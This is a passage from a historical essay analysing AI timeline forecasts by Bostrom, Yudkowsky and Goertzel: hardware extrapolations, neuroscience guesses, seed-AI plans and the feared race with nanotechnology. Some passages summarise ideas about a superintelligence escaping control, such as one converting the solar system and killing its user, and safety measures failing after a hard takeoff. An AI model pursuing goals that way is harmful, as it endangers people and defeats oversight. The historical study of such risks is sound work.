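| 10^17 | 16.02 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.35 | spring 2015 | end of 2023 | (not given separately) |

Three of his four dates are a year or two later than the calculation gives. He did not show his working, but rounding would explain the difference. If he kept 2.5 × 10^17 in the calculation and counted only whole doublings, he would have needed seven for the lower bound and eighteen for the upper. Seven doublings end in December 2004 or the middle of 2008, and eighteen end in December 2015 or December 2024, which matches all four of his dates.

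Bostrom thought Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or after 2012. He saw no particular reason why the doubling should stop then. He expected chip makers to reach the limits of existing silicon technology around 2007, but several techniques in development promised to carry the doubling past those limits. He meant only that nobody could use the law to argue that the doubling would continue after 2012. For later dates, he wrote, one would have to ask what is physically feasible. Knowing that something is feasible doesn't establish when anyone will build it. The window for the lower bound falls within the period for which he trusted the law, but the window for the upper bound, 2015 to 2024, falls entirely outside it. He still concluded that sufficient hardware would "likely" exist by 2025.

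He also checked that memory would not be the bottleneck. He thought one byte per synapse was probably enough. Computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for each operation per second, so a machine fast enough to handle each synapse's 100 signals a second would have about 100 bytes per synapse.

All these dates are for the world's best supercomputers. The American government had ordered its next one, for $94 million, to help maintain its nuclear weapons. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get equally powerful machines. Ten years after 2024 is 2034, which is close to his overall date. But he never derived 2033, and "the first third of the next century" was probably just a round phrase.

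### Fifteen years of neuroscience

Bostrom did not expect programmers to create human-level AI by coding it by hand. The best-known attempt to do so was CYC, whose staff had spent more than a decade entering everyday facts and rules into a database. In the first version of his paper, Bostrom admitted that if this were the only approach, it would not be absurd to believe that human-level AI would never arrive.

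He proposed instead to build an artificial neural network that learns as a child does, by interacting with adults and with the world. Cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already supply this experience. Researchers still had to study the brain to find out which learning rules it uses and what structure it starts with.

Bostrom had doubts about backpropagation, the standard learning method of the time, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and that the real world seldom supplies such detailed corrections. He was wrong about the scaling, since engineers now use backpropagation to train networks with many billions of connections. He preferred Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the two neurons it joins are active together. In 1997 he called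 this rule "perfectly scaleable". In the revised paper, he said only that it might scale better, and added that the brain must supplement it with learning from reward and perhaps with undiscovered methods. He still guessed that the brain uses maybe two or three rules, and that neuroscientists were not far from knowing them.

He considered the initial structure a more serious problem. If every mental ability depended on its own intricate inherited circuit, researchers would have to work out piece by piece what evolution had produced over a very long time. Bostrom gave several reasons to think otherwise, and relied most on the plasticity of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where most higher-level processing happens. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early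 age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Other parts of the cortex can often take over functions lost to an early injury, even a large one.

The cortex also looks remarkably similar across regions and even across species. Humans surpassed other apes in intelligence in too short a time, by evolutionary standards, for much specific content to have evolved in the new tissue.

These arguments are better evidence that the cortex is simple than that the whole brain is. The ferrets' hearing region learned to process images inside an otherwise normal animal, with its instincts and drives intact. Bostrom pointed out that people who lose the hippocampus, a more primitive structure than the cortex, can no longer learn new facts because no other region can replace it. The evolutionary argument covers only the differences between people and apes, and much of what a designer would need to know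 may concern what people and apes share.

Bostrom also considered whales and dolphins, which have larger cortices than people but no abstract language. He suggested that some very simple difference might explain this, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. If so, a network built to his plan, with the right size and learning rules, might also lack the necessary feature, and nobody could say how long it would take to find.

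Bostrom argued that the brain might have only a few basic principles to discover, and then estimated when researchers would know enough about them to use them in a computer. His estimate was "A wild guess: something like fifteen years," which meant 2012, though he did not expect a complete understanding of the brain by then. He pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982, and that researchers would soon have better scanners, more selective drugs, faster computers, and electrodes that record from many cells at once.

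Bostrom's argument depends mostly on his guess that neuroscience would need fifteen years. If the brain were ten times faster than he estimated, his dates would be only three to five years later. If neuroscience needed sixty years, his route would not lead to human-level AI before 2057, however fast computers became. The guess also affects which hardware estimate applies, because the lower one assumes shortcuts that require a good understanding of the cortex.

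It is also the premise with the least support. Neuroscientists made rapid progress between 1982 and 1997, but that does not show how much they still had to learn. In the first version of the paper, Bostrom expected researchers to be able to "begin to implement" the brain's principles after fifteen years. He dropped the word "begin" in the revision, and neither version allows time for building such a network, correcting its design and educating it. But even if the neuroscience had taken 30 years instead of 15, six years would have remained before 2033 for that work.

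The failures of earlier AI research did not lower Bostrom's confidence. He accepted Moravec's explanation that the field had lacked computing power, and concluded that the shortage would soon end. This removes an objection to his guess but gives no reason to believe the fifteen-year figure.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Bostrom expected the last technical step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, to be short. Human-level AIs would help build their successors, and he thought funding would also jump at this point because each further improvement would suddenly be worth much more.

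Bostrom argued that even with no progress in software, faster processors would make the same AI think twice as fast every 18 months. After a few doublings, this would produce what he called weak superintelligence, a mind with about the same abilities as a human one but much faster. Once one AI had mastered a field, its owners could also copy the relevant part into others without repeating the training, whereas a human expert's students have to start from the beginning.

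The argument from processor speed is the most definite of these, but it only supports weak superintelligence, which doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. This route is also fairly slow. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) calculated that if speed doubled every two years, machines could think more than a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years of reaching human level. Seven doublings do give a factor of 128. For such machines to exist by 2033, human-level AI would have to arrive by 2019. The 2033 date therefore requires either the early arrival of human-level AI or the feedback loop, in which AIs improve their own software.

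Bostrom was less sure of the feedback loop in 2000 than in 1998. He wrote that returns might diminish once AI researchers had made the easy improvements, and that there was no clear way to predict whether they would. By 2003 he again leaned towards a fast transition. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) thought that getting from the AI of the day to human level looked much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the final transition might take "days rather than years". He presented this as a possibility and gave no calculation to support it.

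### Why people would build it anyway

Joy hoped that researchers would give up the most dangerous work, but Bostrom had already argued that they probably wouldn't. Every improvement on the way to human-level AI would bring profits, better drugs, relief from dull or dangerous jobs, or a military advantage. He saw no natural point at which opponents could persuade everybody to stop.

Bostrom thought strong political opposition might appear as AI neared human level, because superintelligence could threaten humanity's supremacy or even its survival. He expected development to continue if policymakers could be sure the machines were safe, and probably even if they couldn't. Some people would not mind if machines gradually displaced biological humans, and others would be curious or want profit or power. Together they might prevent governments from agreeing on a ban or enforcing one.

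In the conclusion of the 1997 version, Bostrom wrote that people might want a guarantee of "perpetual obedience". In the revision, he changed this to a guarantee that superior machines would never harm human beings, which is closer to what Yudkowsky later meant by friendliness. Bostrom didn't say in either version how anyone might provide such a guarantee. He discussed safety only as something that might affect whether people build superintelligence, and he concluded that it probably wouldn't stop them.

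Forecasts from computing trends assume that people will keep trying to build general AI, so a successful ban would invalidate their dates. Bostrom gave reasons for this assumption, but they are stronger for the years before human-level AI, when each product is useful and seems harmless, than for the last step, where he expected resistance.

### Longer dates and independent machines

In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, written in 1999, Bostrom made a more modest claim about timing. He wrote that human-level AI "might well" appear within fifty years and that nobody was justified in dismissing the possibility. The earlier paper concerned superintelligence and gave an earlier date, 2033.

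Bostrom now used a doubling time of two years, longer than either of his earlier figures, yet he expected computers to reach 10^17 operations per second before 2019, so slower hardware was not his reason for extending the period. The date was still that early because he started from Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM planned to finish around 2005 and that would perform 10^15 operations per second. The remaining factor of 100 takes 6.6 doublings, or about thirteen years.

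The uncertainty was in the software, for which Bostrom now described two routes. One was to learn the brain's principles, as before, and build a system with a toddler's ability to learn. The other was to scan a preserved brain in enough detail to record every neuron and synapse, then simulate that brain on a computer. The second route did not require understanding higher thought, but it needed scanning technology that did not exist. He expected that technology to come from nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build machines with atomic precision. He did not repeat his guess of fifteen years.

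The journal *Futures* published the article in 2003 with five commentaries. Bostrom's reply, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, restated his claim more strongly, as a "substantial probability" that machines would outsmart people within fifty years. One commentator, Ellen Jenkins, objected that most AI researchers were working towards much smaller goals. Bostrom agreed, but said his argument had never depended on what most researchers were doing. She also accused him of measuring intelligence by processor speed. He answered that speed only shows what hardware a copy of human thought would need, and that intelligence also depends on software.

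Another commentator, Jerry Ravetz, pointed out that large computer systems constantly malfunction. If software becomes buggier as it grows, faster machines may bring no gain. Bostrom replied that the brain works reliably although its components are unreliable and somewhat haphazardly organised, so a system modelled on it could tolerate errors that would stop an ordinary program. That is a good answer if somebody copies the brain's design. Bostrom also conceded that the software problem seemed harder than the hardware problem.

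Bostrom also explained why this technology would raise a different moral question from earlier ones. A machine with general intelligence could take the initiative and make its own plans, so he thought it a mistake to regard it as a mere tool. These abilities are close to the threshold that Goertzel and Yudkowsky had in mind, and Bostrom expected machines to cross it as soon as they reached human level. Economists might have to count such machines as labour instead of capital. The machines could also multiply quickly, since copying an AI would cost almost nothing apart from the hardware to run it.

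He soon began to treat superintelligence explicitly as a danger. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed ways humanity might go extinct, roughly in order of probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for further analysis.

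In the 2003 essay, Bostrom adopted Yudkowsky's remedy of making friendliness the machine's top goal. He agreed that such a machine would not choose to give up the goal, since doing so would make the goal harder to achieve. He limited the argument to machines with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, and took this as a reason to build them that way. People often have no identifiable top goal, so the reasoning need not apply to them.

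He was very cautious about timing in this essay, saying only that he saw no good reason to assign a negligible probability to superintelligence within the lifetime of some people then alive. A child born in 2003 could easily live until 2090, so this period ends nearly sixty years later than the 1998 paper's. He added that even a small probability of an early arrival would justify serious thought, given the stakes.

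Yet he wanted superintelligence sooner rather than later. If nanotechnology comes first, he reasoned, humanity has to survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and is friendly, it can help with nanotechnology, so humanity faces only one great risk. He therefore recommended building it "with great care, as soon as possible", but care and speed can conflict. If learning to make a machine friendly takes decades, hastening superintelligence makes it more dangerous, and his argument works only if the reduction in other risks outweighs the added danger. He did not try to estimate either quantity.

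### The postscripts

Bostrom kept updating the 1998 paper. In October 1998 he reported that the American government had ordered a machine for 2000 that would perform 10^13 operations per second, which was on or slightly ahead of schedule. In August 2000, when IBM's plans for Blue Gene were known, he wrote that hardware was advancing somewhat faster than expected. Because the new supercomputers relied on many processors working in parallel, he now thought the relevant measure was the computing power that, say, $100 million would buy, rather than the speed of a single processor. He noted that software progress was harder to measure.

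By October 2005 the fastest supercomputer, Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. This was about a quarter of the speed Bostrom had predicted five years earlier for the Blue Gene project, but it was well past the lower bound and came within his window of 2004 to 2008. Supercomputer speed had doubled about every thirteen months since December 1997, close to the faster of his two rates. He also reported that researchers who reproduced the early stages of hearing had arrived at the same whole-brain estimate as Moravec, 10^14. This agreement suggests that Moravec's estimate depended less on his choice of the retina, although early hearing is also a low-level sense and provides little evidence about the rest of the cortex.

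No dramatic breakthrough in general AI had followed, which shows that the lower bound established little by itself. This does not refute the paper, because Bostrom had given neuroscientists until 2012 and had allowed ten years for AI researchers to get the hardware.

The same postscript discusses the Blue Brain project, which a Swiss institute and IBM had started that May to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine biological detail, on a computer performing 22.8 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, two hundred times his upper bound. (His own count of 10^11 neurons gives 2 × 10^20, so he may have counted only the cortex.) From the 2005 record, computer speed would have to double a little over sixteen times to reach his figure, which would take until about 2022 or 2030 at his two rates.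 He still expected much cruder simulated neurons to be sufficient, and thought a successful Blue Brain would give firm evidence of an upper limit on the computing power needed.

In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately. By outlining the case for superintelligence by 2033, he had not meant to deny that one could also outline a case against it. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by that date "less than a 50% probability".

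### A case and a forecast

Someone who outlines a case collects the reasons for believing something and shows that they fit together. A forecaster also has to consider the reasons against it and what might go wrong along the way, and then give a probability. That probability can be below 50% even when every step of the case is likely. Suppose a reader of the paper gives an 80% chance to each of four steps: the hardware arrives in time, the neuroscience does too, somebody then builds a human-level AI, and superintelligence follows by 2033. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The reader can therefore find each step persuasive and still doubt the date. Other routes to superintelligence would raise the total somewhat.

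Bostrom may have meant this in 1997, or he may have retreated when no breakthrough came. The wording partly supports him. In the 1997 version he already described himself as outlining "the case for believing", and he called his central premise a wild guess, so he was not claiming certainty. In the 2003 essay, he cited his own paper, together with books by Moravec and Kurzweil, for the view that there was "a substantial chance" of superintelligence within a few decades. That is compatible with less than 50%, and he wrote it five years before the clarification. But the paper's title is a question about how long it will be before superintelligence, its abstract gives a date, and Bostrom attached no probability to that date for ten years, so readers had some excuse for taking 2033 as his prediction.

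The difference matters less for deciding whether to work on friendliness, because the argument about preparation time requires only a serious chance of early arrival. In the same postscript, Bostrom said that people should take the possibility of superintelligence by 2033 seriously. But he never said how far below 50% his estimate was, and a planner would want to know whether he meant 40% or 5%.

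Bostrom's next statement, *Superintelligence* (2009), was vaguer still. In this short answer to a question that the website Edge put to many scientists and writers, he said that human-level AI did not seem imminent and might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. He thought nobody was in a position to know which, and recommended giving some real weight to each possibility.

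## Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, 1996 to 2005

Yudkowsky's dates are harder to interpret than Bostrom's estimates of when somebody might build superintelligence, because Yudkowsky meant to build it himself. Some are forecasts of what would happen if he did nothing, and others are deadlines for his own project. The dates also refer to several different events.

| When he gave the date | Event | Date |
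|---|---|---|
| 1996, possibly revised later | Singularity, by the arithmetic of shrinking doublings | 2021 |
| January 1999 | Everything settled, by a Singularity or by disaster | 2025 (2005 at the earliest, 2040 at the latest) |
| March 1999 | A seed AI passes human intelligence | 2020 as the "most realistic" date, 2006 if his own project went as well as possible |
| March 1999 | War with nanotechnological weapons | before 2015 (2003 at the earliest) |
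| 1999 | Working nanotechnology | 2010 at the latest |
| 1999–2000 | His target for completing a seed AI | 2010, preferably 2005 |
| 2001 | The Institute's own AI passes human intelligence | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 |

### The shrinking doublings

Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* on a mailing list in November 1996, when he was 17. He thought discussing life after the Singularity was futile because people cannot comprehend beings smarter than themselves. He instead offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

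Yudkowsky opens the essay by asking what happens once AIs do the research that makes computers faster. Laurel Papworth (2005) reproduced the opening on her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Yudkowsky observed that computing speed doubles every two years. Since somebody has to do the research, it really doubles every two years of work. If AIs take over the research and run on the computers they improve, speed doubles every two *subjective* years of work, and a mind running twice as fast gets through two subjective years in one calendar year.

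So the AIs' speed doubles two years after they reach human equivalence. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, then six weeks. The intervals add up to a finite time:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years

After ten doublings, the AIs think 1,024 times faster than at the start, and only a day and a half of the four years remains. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into that time. No real computer can become infinitely fast, but the argument doesn't depend on that, since thirty doublings are enough to make the AIs a billion times faster.

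Yudkowsky calculated a date of 2021 from the speed of computers at the time, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* dates the calculation to 1996 and describes it as hardware extrapolation plus a simple model of hardware that improves itself. One copy, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky 2001), is dated May 2001, so the figure may come from a later revision.

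If the self-improvement loop takes four years and ends in 2021, it must begin in 2017. The other 21 of the 25 years from 1996 to 2021 come from ordinary hardware extrapolation like Moravec's, so the date is about as uncertain as any other date for hardware parity. If the brain were a hundred times more powerful than he assumed, parity would come thirteen years later and the Singularity in 2034.

The calculation also assumes that the software will be ready as soon as the hardware is, which Vinge had thought unlikely. Its other assumptions are about the loop.

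The argument requires research to speed up in exact proportion to the processors, so thinking must be the only thing that takes time. Suppose instead that each doubling takes eighteen months of thought and six months to build and equip a chip factory, and that faster minds shorten only the thought. Ten doublings then take eight years instead of four. More importantly, no doubling can take less than six months, so the doublings settle into a remarkable but steady pace instead of accelerating without limit.

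The four-year total also requires each doubling to take the same amount of thought as the last. If each one takes r times as much as the one before, the total is 4 / (2 − r) years. That is four years for r = 1, which is Yudkowsky's case, eight for r = 1.5, and forty for r = 1.9. If r is 2, the growing difficulty cancels the growing speed, so every doubling takes two years and Moore's law continues. Nobody knew what r would be for minds that design their own processors.

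Papworth compared the passage to an old joke that extrapolates the growth in Elvis impersonators since the 1950s and concludes that they will make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The comparison is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky at least described a mechanism that would sustain the trend he projected. But he gave it only a few lines and didn't argue that the rest of the computer industry would keep pace.

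### The race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky added to his calculation that he would like to do it sooner. By 1999 he was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology. He expected armies to use it for weapons that could destroy the planet, and he also worried about "grey goo", tiny self-copying machines that escape control and consume everything. In January of that year, when he was 19, he told the mailing list in *Major Technologies* that "one way or the other, it should all be over by" 2025. He called a seed AI humanity's best hope. In a follow-up, he explained that he would not ask for more time because Zyvex, a company developing nanotechnology, "won't wait".

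*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later critique, quotes much of his case for expecting nanotechnology soon from an essay he last revised in 1999. He pointed out that laboratories could already produce any DNA sequence and turn it into the corresponding protein, and that other machines could position single atoms and had recently formed chemical bonds with them. He thought 100K of information from the future would be enough to specify a protein that built a device that gave us nanotechnology overnight. He recalled a graph projecting that engineers would be able to handle objects the size of an atom in about 2035, but he thought recent advances had made it out of date. As far as Yudkowsky knew, Eric Drexler, the engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* had popularised nanotechnology, was by then predicting it for 2013. Yudkowsky's own guess was "no later than 2010".

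His example of information from the future relies on the same unsupported inference as the hardware forecasts. It shows that the missing ingredient was knowledge, but not how long people would need to find it.

In March 1999 he considered 2020 the most realistic date for a seed AI to pass human intelligence, but expected a war with nanotechnological weapons, or "nanowar", before 2015. If all went well, his own project, then called Elisson, might succeed in 2006, but nanowar might break out as early as 2003. Nanowar came first on both his realistic and his earliest dates, and he gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving. Another member of the list, den Otter (1999), quoted these figures in a reply headed *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*.

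In a passage of the same message that appears in *is rushing friendly ai our best hope of preventing grey goo*, Yudkowsky wrote that from an altruistic point of view he did not care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years. He worried that a longer wait would give humanity more chances to wipe itself out.

He worked out his dates most carefully in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999), which he revised until 2001. He estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at the current rate and none of the others arrived first. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040. He gave nanotechnology a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015 and a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with a midpoint of 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments.

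The hurry follows from these percentages. If the remaining chance outside each range splits evenly between earlier and later dates, an AI finished in 2020 would have a 2.5% chance of arriving before nanotechnology, one finished in 2010 somewhat better than an even chance, and one finished in 2005 more than an 80% chance. With the midpoint moved to 2010, an AI finished that year would have an even chance at best.

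Yudkowsky accordingly set 2010 as the target for his seed AI, with 2005 preferable, and added that this was "not the most likely date". He thought money could speed up AI by ten years but could not speed up uploading by thirty. Yudkowsky (1999) had explained this attitude on the list that June, writing that a "Singularitarian", someone working to bring about the Singularity, sees goals where a futurist sees possibilities.

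Yudkowsky gave less support for the claim that nanotechnology would be fatal. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make war unlikely, and that nanoweapons would lack them. But he admitted that he had trouble picturing the descent into chaos and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or how long each would last. When a sceptic on the list told him how bizarre the discussion looked to an outsider, Yudkowsky (1999) answered that a 1% chance of Earth's destruction was obviously possible, and asked why it couldn't be 10%, 70% or 95%. That is a fair reply to anybody who thinks disaster is impossible, but it gives no reason to choose 70% over 1%.

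Den Otter objected that Yudkowsky had the dangers backwards. He considered nanoweapons "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas humans facing a superhuman mind would be like monkeys facing a god. He wanted to delay the Singularity until he could become superhuman himself. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that an AI might well be benevolent, but grey goo would certainly not decide to spare anyone. He concluded that people would do best to create a superhuman AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of the relative odds that it would be hostile or benevolent. He wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that humanity was in no position to be "picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity it got.

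At this stage, Yudkowsky's short horizon was a reason not to take time over friendliness. Suppose a rushed AI has a 50% chance of being friendly, and a careful one, ready ten years later, has a 90% chance. If humanity has only a 30% chance of surviving those ten years, waiting works out well 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9), so rushing is better. If humanity has an 80% chance, waiting works out well 72% of the time, so waiting is much better. Den Otter and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the danger from AI, but Yudkowsky's conclusion depended mostly on his estimate of the danger from nanotechnology. Bostrom's 2003 advice to build superintelligence "as soon as possible" involves the same comparison.

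Yudkowsky also planned for losing the race, proposing space stations where a remnant of humanity could survive and a "brute-force" seed AI. Programmers would design the AI in advance, to run on the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He took encouragement from Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. By his account, Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, so it could be called a billionth as smart. (Moravec's figure was 200 million positions a second.) Yudkowsky left open whether brute force could also work for general intelligence, though he thought human evolution made it worth trying.

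### From an industry to a small team

Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would need a tremendous amount of original design and programming, not just a simple principle and a lot of hardware. Bostrom had little hope for AI that programmers wrote by hand. Yudkowsky still gave an earlier date than Bostrom because he thought the seed AI could begin well below human intelligence, so the programmers could stop early and leave the rest to it.

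Yudkowsky's main evidence was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that developed its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and said it had performed promisingly in areas from game-playing to chip design. He thought it was the only attempt anyone had made at an actual mind, and found this "oddly comforting" because it meant there was no long history of failure to explain. But one program is very little evidence, and Eurisko had not improved itself to anywhere near human level.

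In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky argued that no single project with realistic funding could write a whole mind. He wanted volunteers to develop the core architecture, Aicore, as open-source software, and an industry to grow up around it, as one had around Linux. The first product would be a tool to help programmers find errors. He compared human programmers to blind painters, because people have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex" for source code. Information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, and he expected companies to adopt anything that made software substantially cheaper. Their programmers would then improve the AI for their own reasons.

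The first piece was to be a new programming language, Flare. Its purpose would become clear only later, with a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that could optimise itself. The planned stages after that led up to "Transcendence". Yudkowsky expected to run the final program on rented supercomputers. He had dropped an earlier plan to spread it over the internet, partly because such a visible project would attract regulation.

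Yudkowsky estimated that about $100,000 would get the work started, provided that $300,000 was available to keep it going for three years. This would pay for one developer to work on Flare and for Yudkowsky to work on Aicore. He hoped to have a couple of dozen staff once a major sponsor appeared, but conceded that even that many might not finish by 2005 or 2010.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that much depended on talent. He quoted a version of McCarthy's joke in which AI needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects", and said that he aspired to be the Drexler of transhuman AI. He thought his existing ideas were enough for the plan, although he was sure that in five years everybody would look back on them and laugh.

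Yudkowsky abandoned much of this plan soon after the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. In a note at the top of the document, he wrote that the industry might be unnecessary, that the Institute did not currently intend to work in the open, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, set out in the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) had based his guesses about life after the Singularity on the first version, already a "200K-tome". In version 2.2 he aimed to describe the principles, architecture and components of a complete mind, and he called it the first serious attempt to design an AI that could become smarter than people.

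Within about two years, Yudkowsky had lowered his estimate of the labour required from an industry to a team, because of a theory that nobody had tested. On 19 April 2001, after the journalist Declan McCullagh published an article about the Institute, Yudkowsky wrote to him that it had no code, in a message that Eugene Leitl (2001) forwarded to a mailing list. Yudkowsky was exasperated with people who held this against him. He wrote that the Institute said so openly and begged for the money to start writing some, and he asked how these people thought code got written.

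There was no program because the money was lacking, so the lack of a program is not evidence that the theory was wrong. But without one, Yudkowsky had no results to check his schedule against, whereas Moravec could at least measure what his robots did with each new processor.

The confidence extended to the programming language Flare. In the foreword to its documentation, also from 2001, the project promised concepts "that have never been seen before" and solutions to problems that no other language could realistically handle. In 2002 Yudkowsky developed the theory further in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. By 2005 he regarded that version as out of date too, and was describing the programmers he would need for a project based on its successor. He saw a trade-off between the depth of the theory, the time the project would take, the number of people and how clever they had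 to be. With the new theory the project might need fewer people, but "those few people will have to be brilliant".

A better theory can save labour, but Yudkowsky also wrote that the theory of AI was much easier than the practice. If so, progress in theory is weak evidence of how much work is left.

### The forecast of 2001

The Institute's best-known forecast dates from 2001. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Yudkowsky then believed that his small team could build an AI that would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Boys Who Cried AI, a website that archives failed predictions, words the forecast differently and lists the predicted arrival simply as 2010.

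Yudkowsky was estimating when his own organisation, which was then still looking for the money to begin, would build a transhuman AI, rather than when anyone would.

*The Plan to Singularity* had given 2005 to 2010 as a target, expressly not the most likely date, and had predicted AI in 2020 at the current rate of progress. By 2001 the target years had become the probable ones, and 2020 had become the latest year in the range. The founding of the Institute could justify this change, since a forecast should account for a new project that intends to speed up progress. But a project with no code and little money should not move a forecast by ten years unless its theory is very good, and Yudkowsky was the main judge of whether it was.

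He later explained that he had started from his real guess for the Singularity, about 2008 to 2015, and widened it until the event seemed unlikely to fall outside the range. This added three years at the near end and five at the far end. Widening a guess is better than publishing it bare, but people usually stop too soon because they are still thinking about where they started. Allowing for doubt about the whole approach, such as whether a small team can write a mind at all, would have meant adding decades at the far end.

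Yudkowsky also denied at one point that he was projecting a date. He said 2005 was a target, which he would have a reasonable chance of meeting with a hundred million dollars a year, a thousand times the sum he had thought necessary to get started. Repeating the 2005 date without the funding condition therefore misstated his claim. The Institute hoped to finish in about 2008.

In the email to McCullagh he was less hopeful than the word "probably" suggests. He saw a good chance that the government would interfere and ruin the Singularity, and said he was doing the work because it offered the best chance available, not necessarily because he thought success was likely. The dates make most sense as conditional on the project finding money and being left alone, and he gave no figure for how likely that was. He has since called all his writing dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

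### Friendliness on a short schedule

In January 1999 Yudkowsky spoke of making a seed AI "sane", which he thought was mostly a matter of not doing stupid things. He believed that his *Coding a Transhuman AI* already covered most of the major precautions, and that others could build a sane AI from it if a truck hit him. Two and a half years later he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work on the same problem.

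By then Yudkowsky no longer treated superhuman AI as a gamble that humanity had to take. He wrote that the consequences of failure could be as large as those of success, with no upper limit on either, depending on how powerful the AI became. He ruled out safety measures that work only while an AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. He thought such measures might work very well in the short term but would then fail utterly. A team that expected a hard takeoff would get no warning before the measures failed.

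He explained in the preface that the Institute's separate guidelines recommended "design features that may become necessary in the near future to ensure forward compatibility". The "near future" refers to when the features may be needed, not to when transhuman AI would arrive. A project would need them while its system was still weak, because foundations are hard to replace later. He titled another section "Singularity-Safing" and subtitled it "In Case of Singularity, Break Glass", which suggests emergency equipment installed well before anyone expects a fire.

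He still opposed slowing down. In the table of contents he marked regulation and relinquishment (Joy's remedy) with a minus sign, and selective support for some projects with a plus. In *The Plan to Singularity* he had gone further, proposing to resist any regulation of AI or, failing that, to evade it. He mentioned moving the open-source project to Australia or even China. His opposition follows from the race, since a ban that delayed AI researchers but not nanotechnologists would make the outcome he most feared more likely.

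Yudkowsky could have both speed and friendliness only if friendliness added little work. Suppose it took a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. If a team needed seven years for everything else, from 2001 to 2008, the same people would finish about eight months later with friendliness included. That delay would be worth accepting even in a race. But if learning to make an AI friendly took twenty years, a project that began in 2001 could not produce a friendly AI before 2021, after the last year of his range, and he would have to choose between the two dangers.

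## Goertzel and the builders of general AI, 2000 to 2009

Goertzel was also trying to build the machine he wrote about, and unlike Yudkowsky in 2001, he already had a great deal of code. In his May 2002 essay on AI morality, he expected AGI "not too far in the future" but gave no date for it. The only years he named were 2040 to 2060, for a Singularity of some sort, if current trends in technology continued.

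Goertzel conceded that progress might flatten because human systems have inertia, but thought this would no longer matter once AGIs did most of the research. His argument requires AGI to come before the Singularity, though he did not say how long before. In a footnote, he referred readers to two books by Kurzweil, one not yet published, for the claim that AGI would exist at all. Kurzweil's hardware curves implied roughly human-level AI around 2029, but Goertzel did not repeat the year.

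The essay's urgency comes from the possibility of a hard takeoff, which is a reason to finish the moral work before the first AGI runs but gives no reason to expect the first AGI soon.

### Webmind

A year earlier he had been much more specific. In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) described an unfinished program that would know what it was, converse in simple English and learn from experience. If his team found money, he thought they could complete the first version in 9 to 24 months, or between January 2002 and April 2003. This version would be stupider than people overall. Within another couple of years, by about 2004 or 2005, a version might be competitive with people, and the team would be able to let the program rewrite its own source code. He guessed that the rise from there to superhuman intelligence would take years, not hours.

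He thought the hardware of 2001 was, for the first time, barely adequate, so none of this had to wait for the cheap brain-equivalent computers that Moravec had forecast.

Goertzel and some friends had founded Webmind Inc. in 1997 to create and sell the first truly intelligent program. A week after the company closed, he told its story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel 2001). The design followed his theory that a mind is a population of small agents that recognise patterns in one another, create new agents, and together produce intelligence. The program was to be a "baby" that lived in a digital world of files and directories and learned language by analogy with its own life. For example, it might understand a person's move to a new house by comparing it to moving a file from one directory to another. The team had not yet got this part to work.

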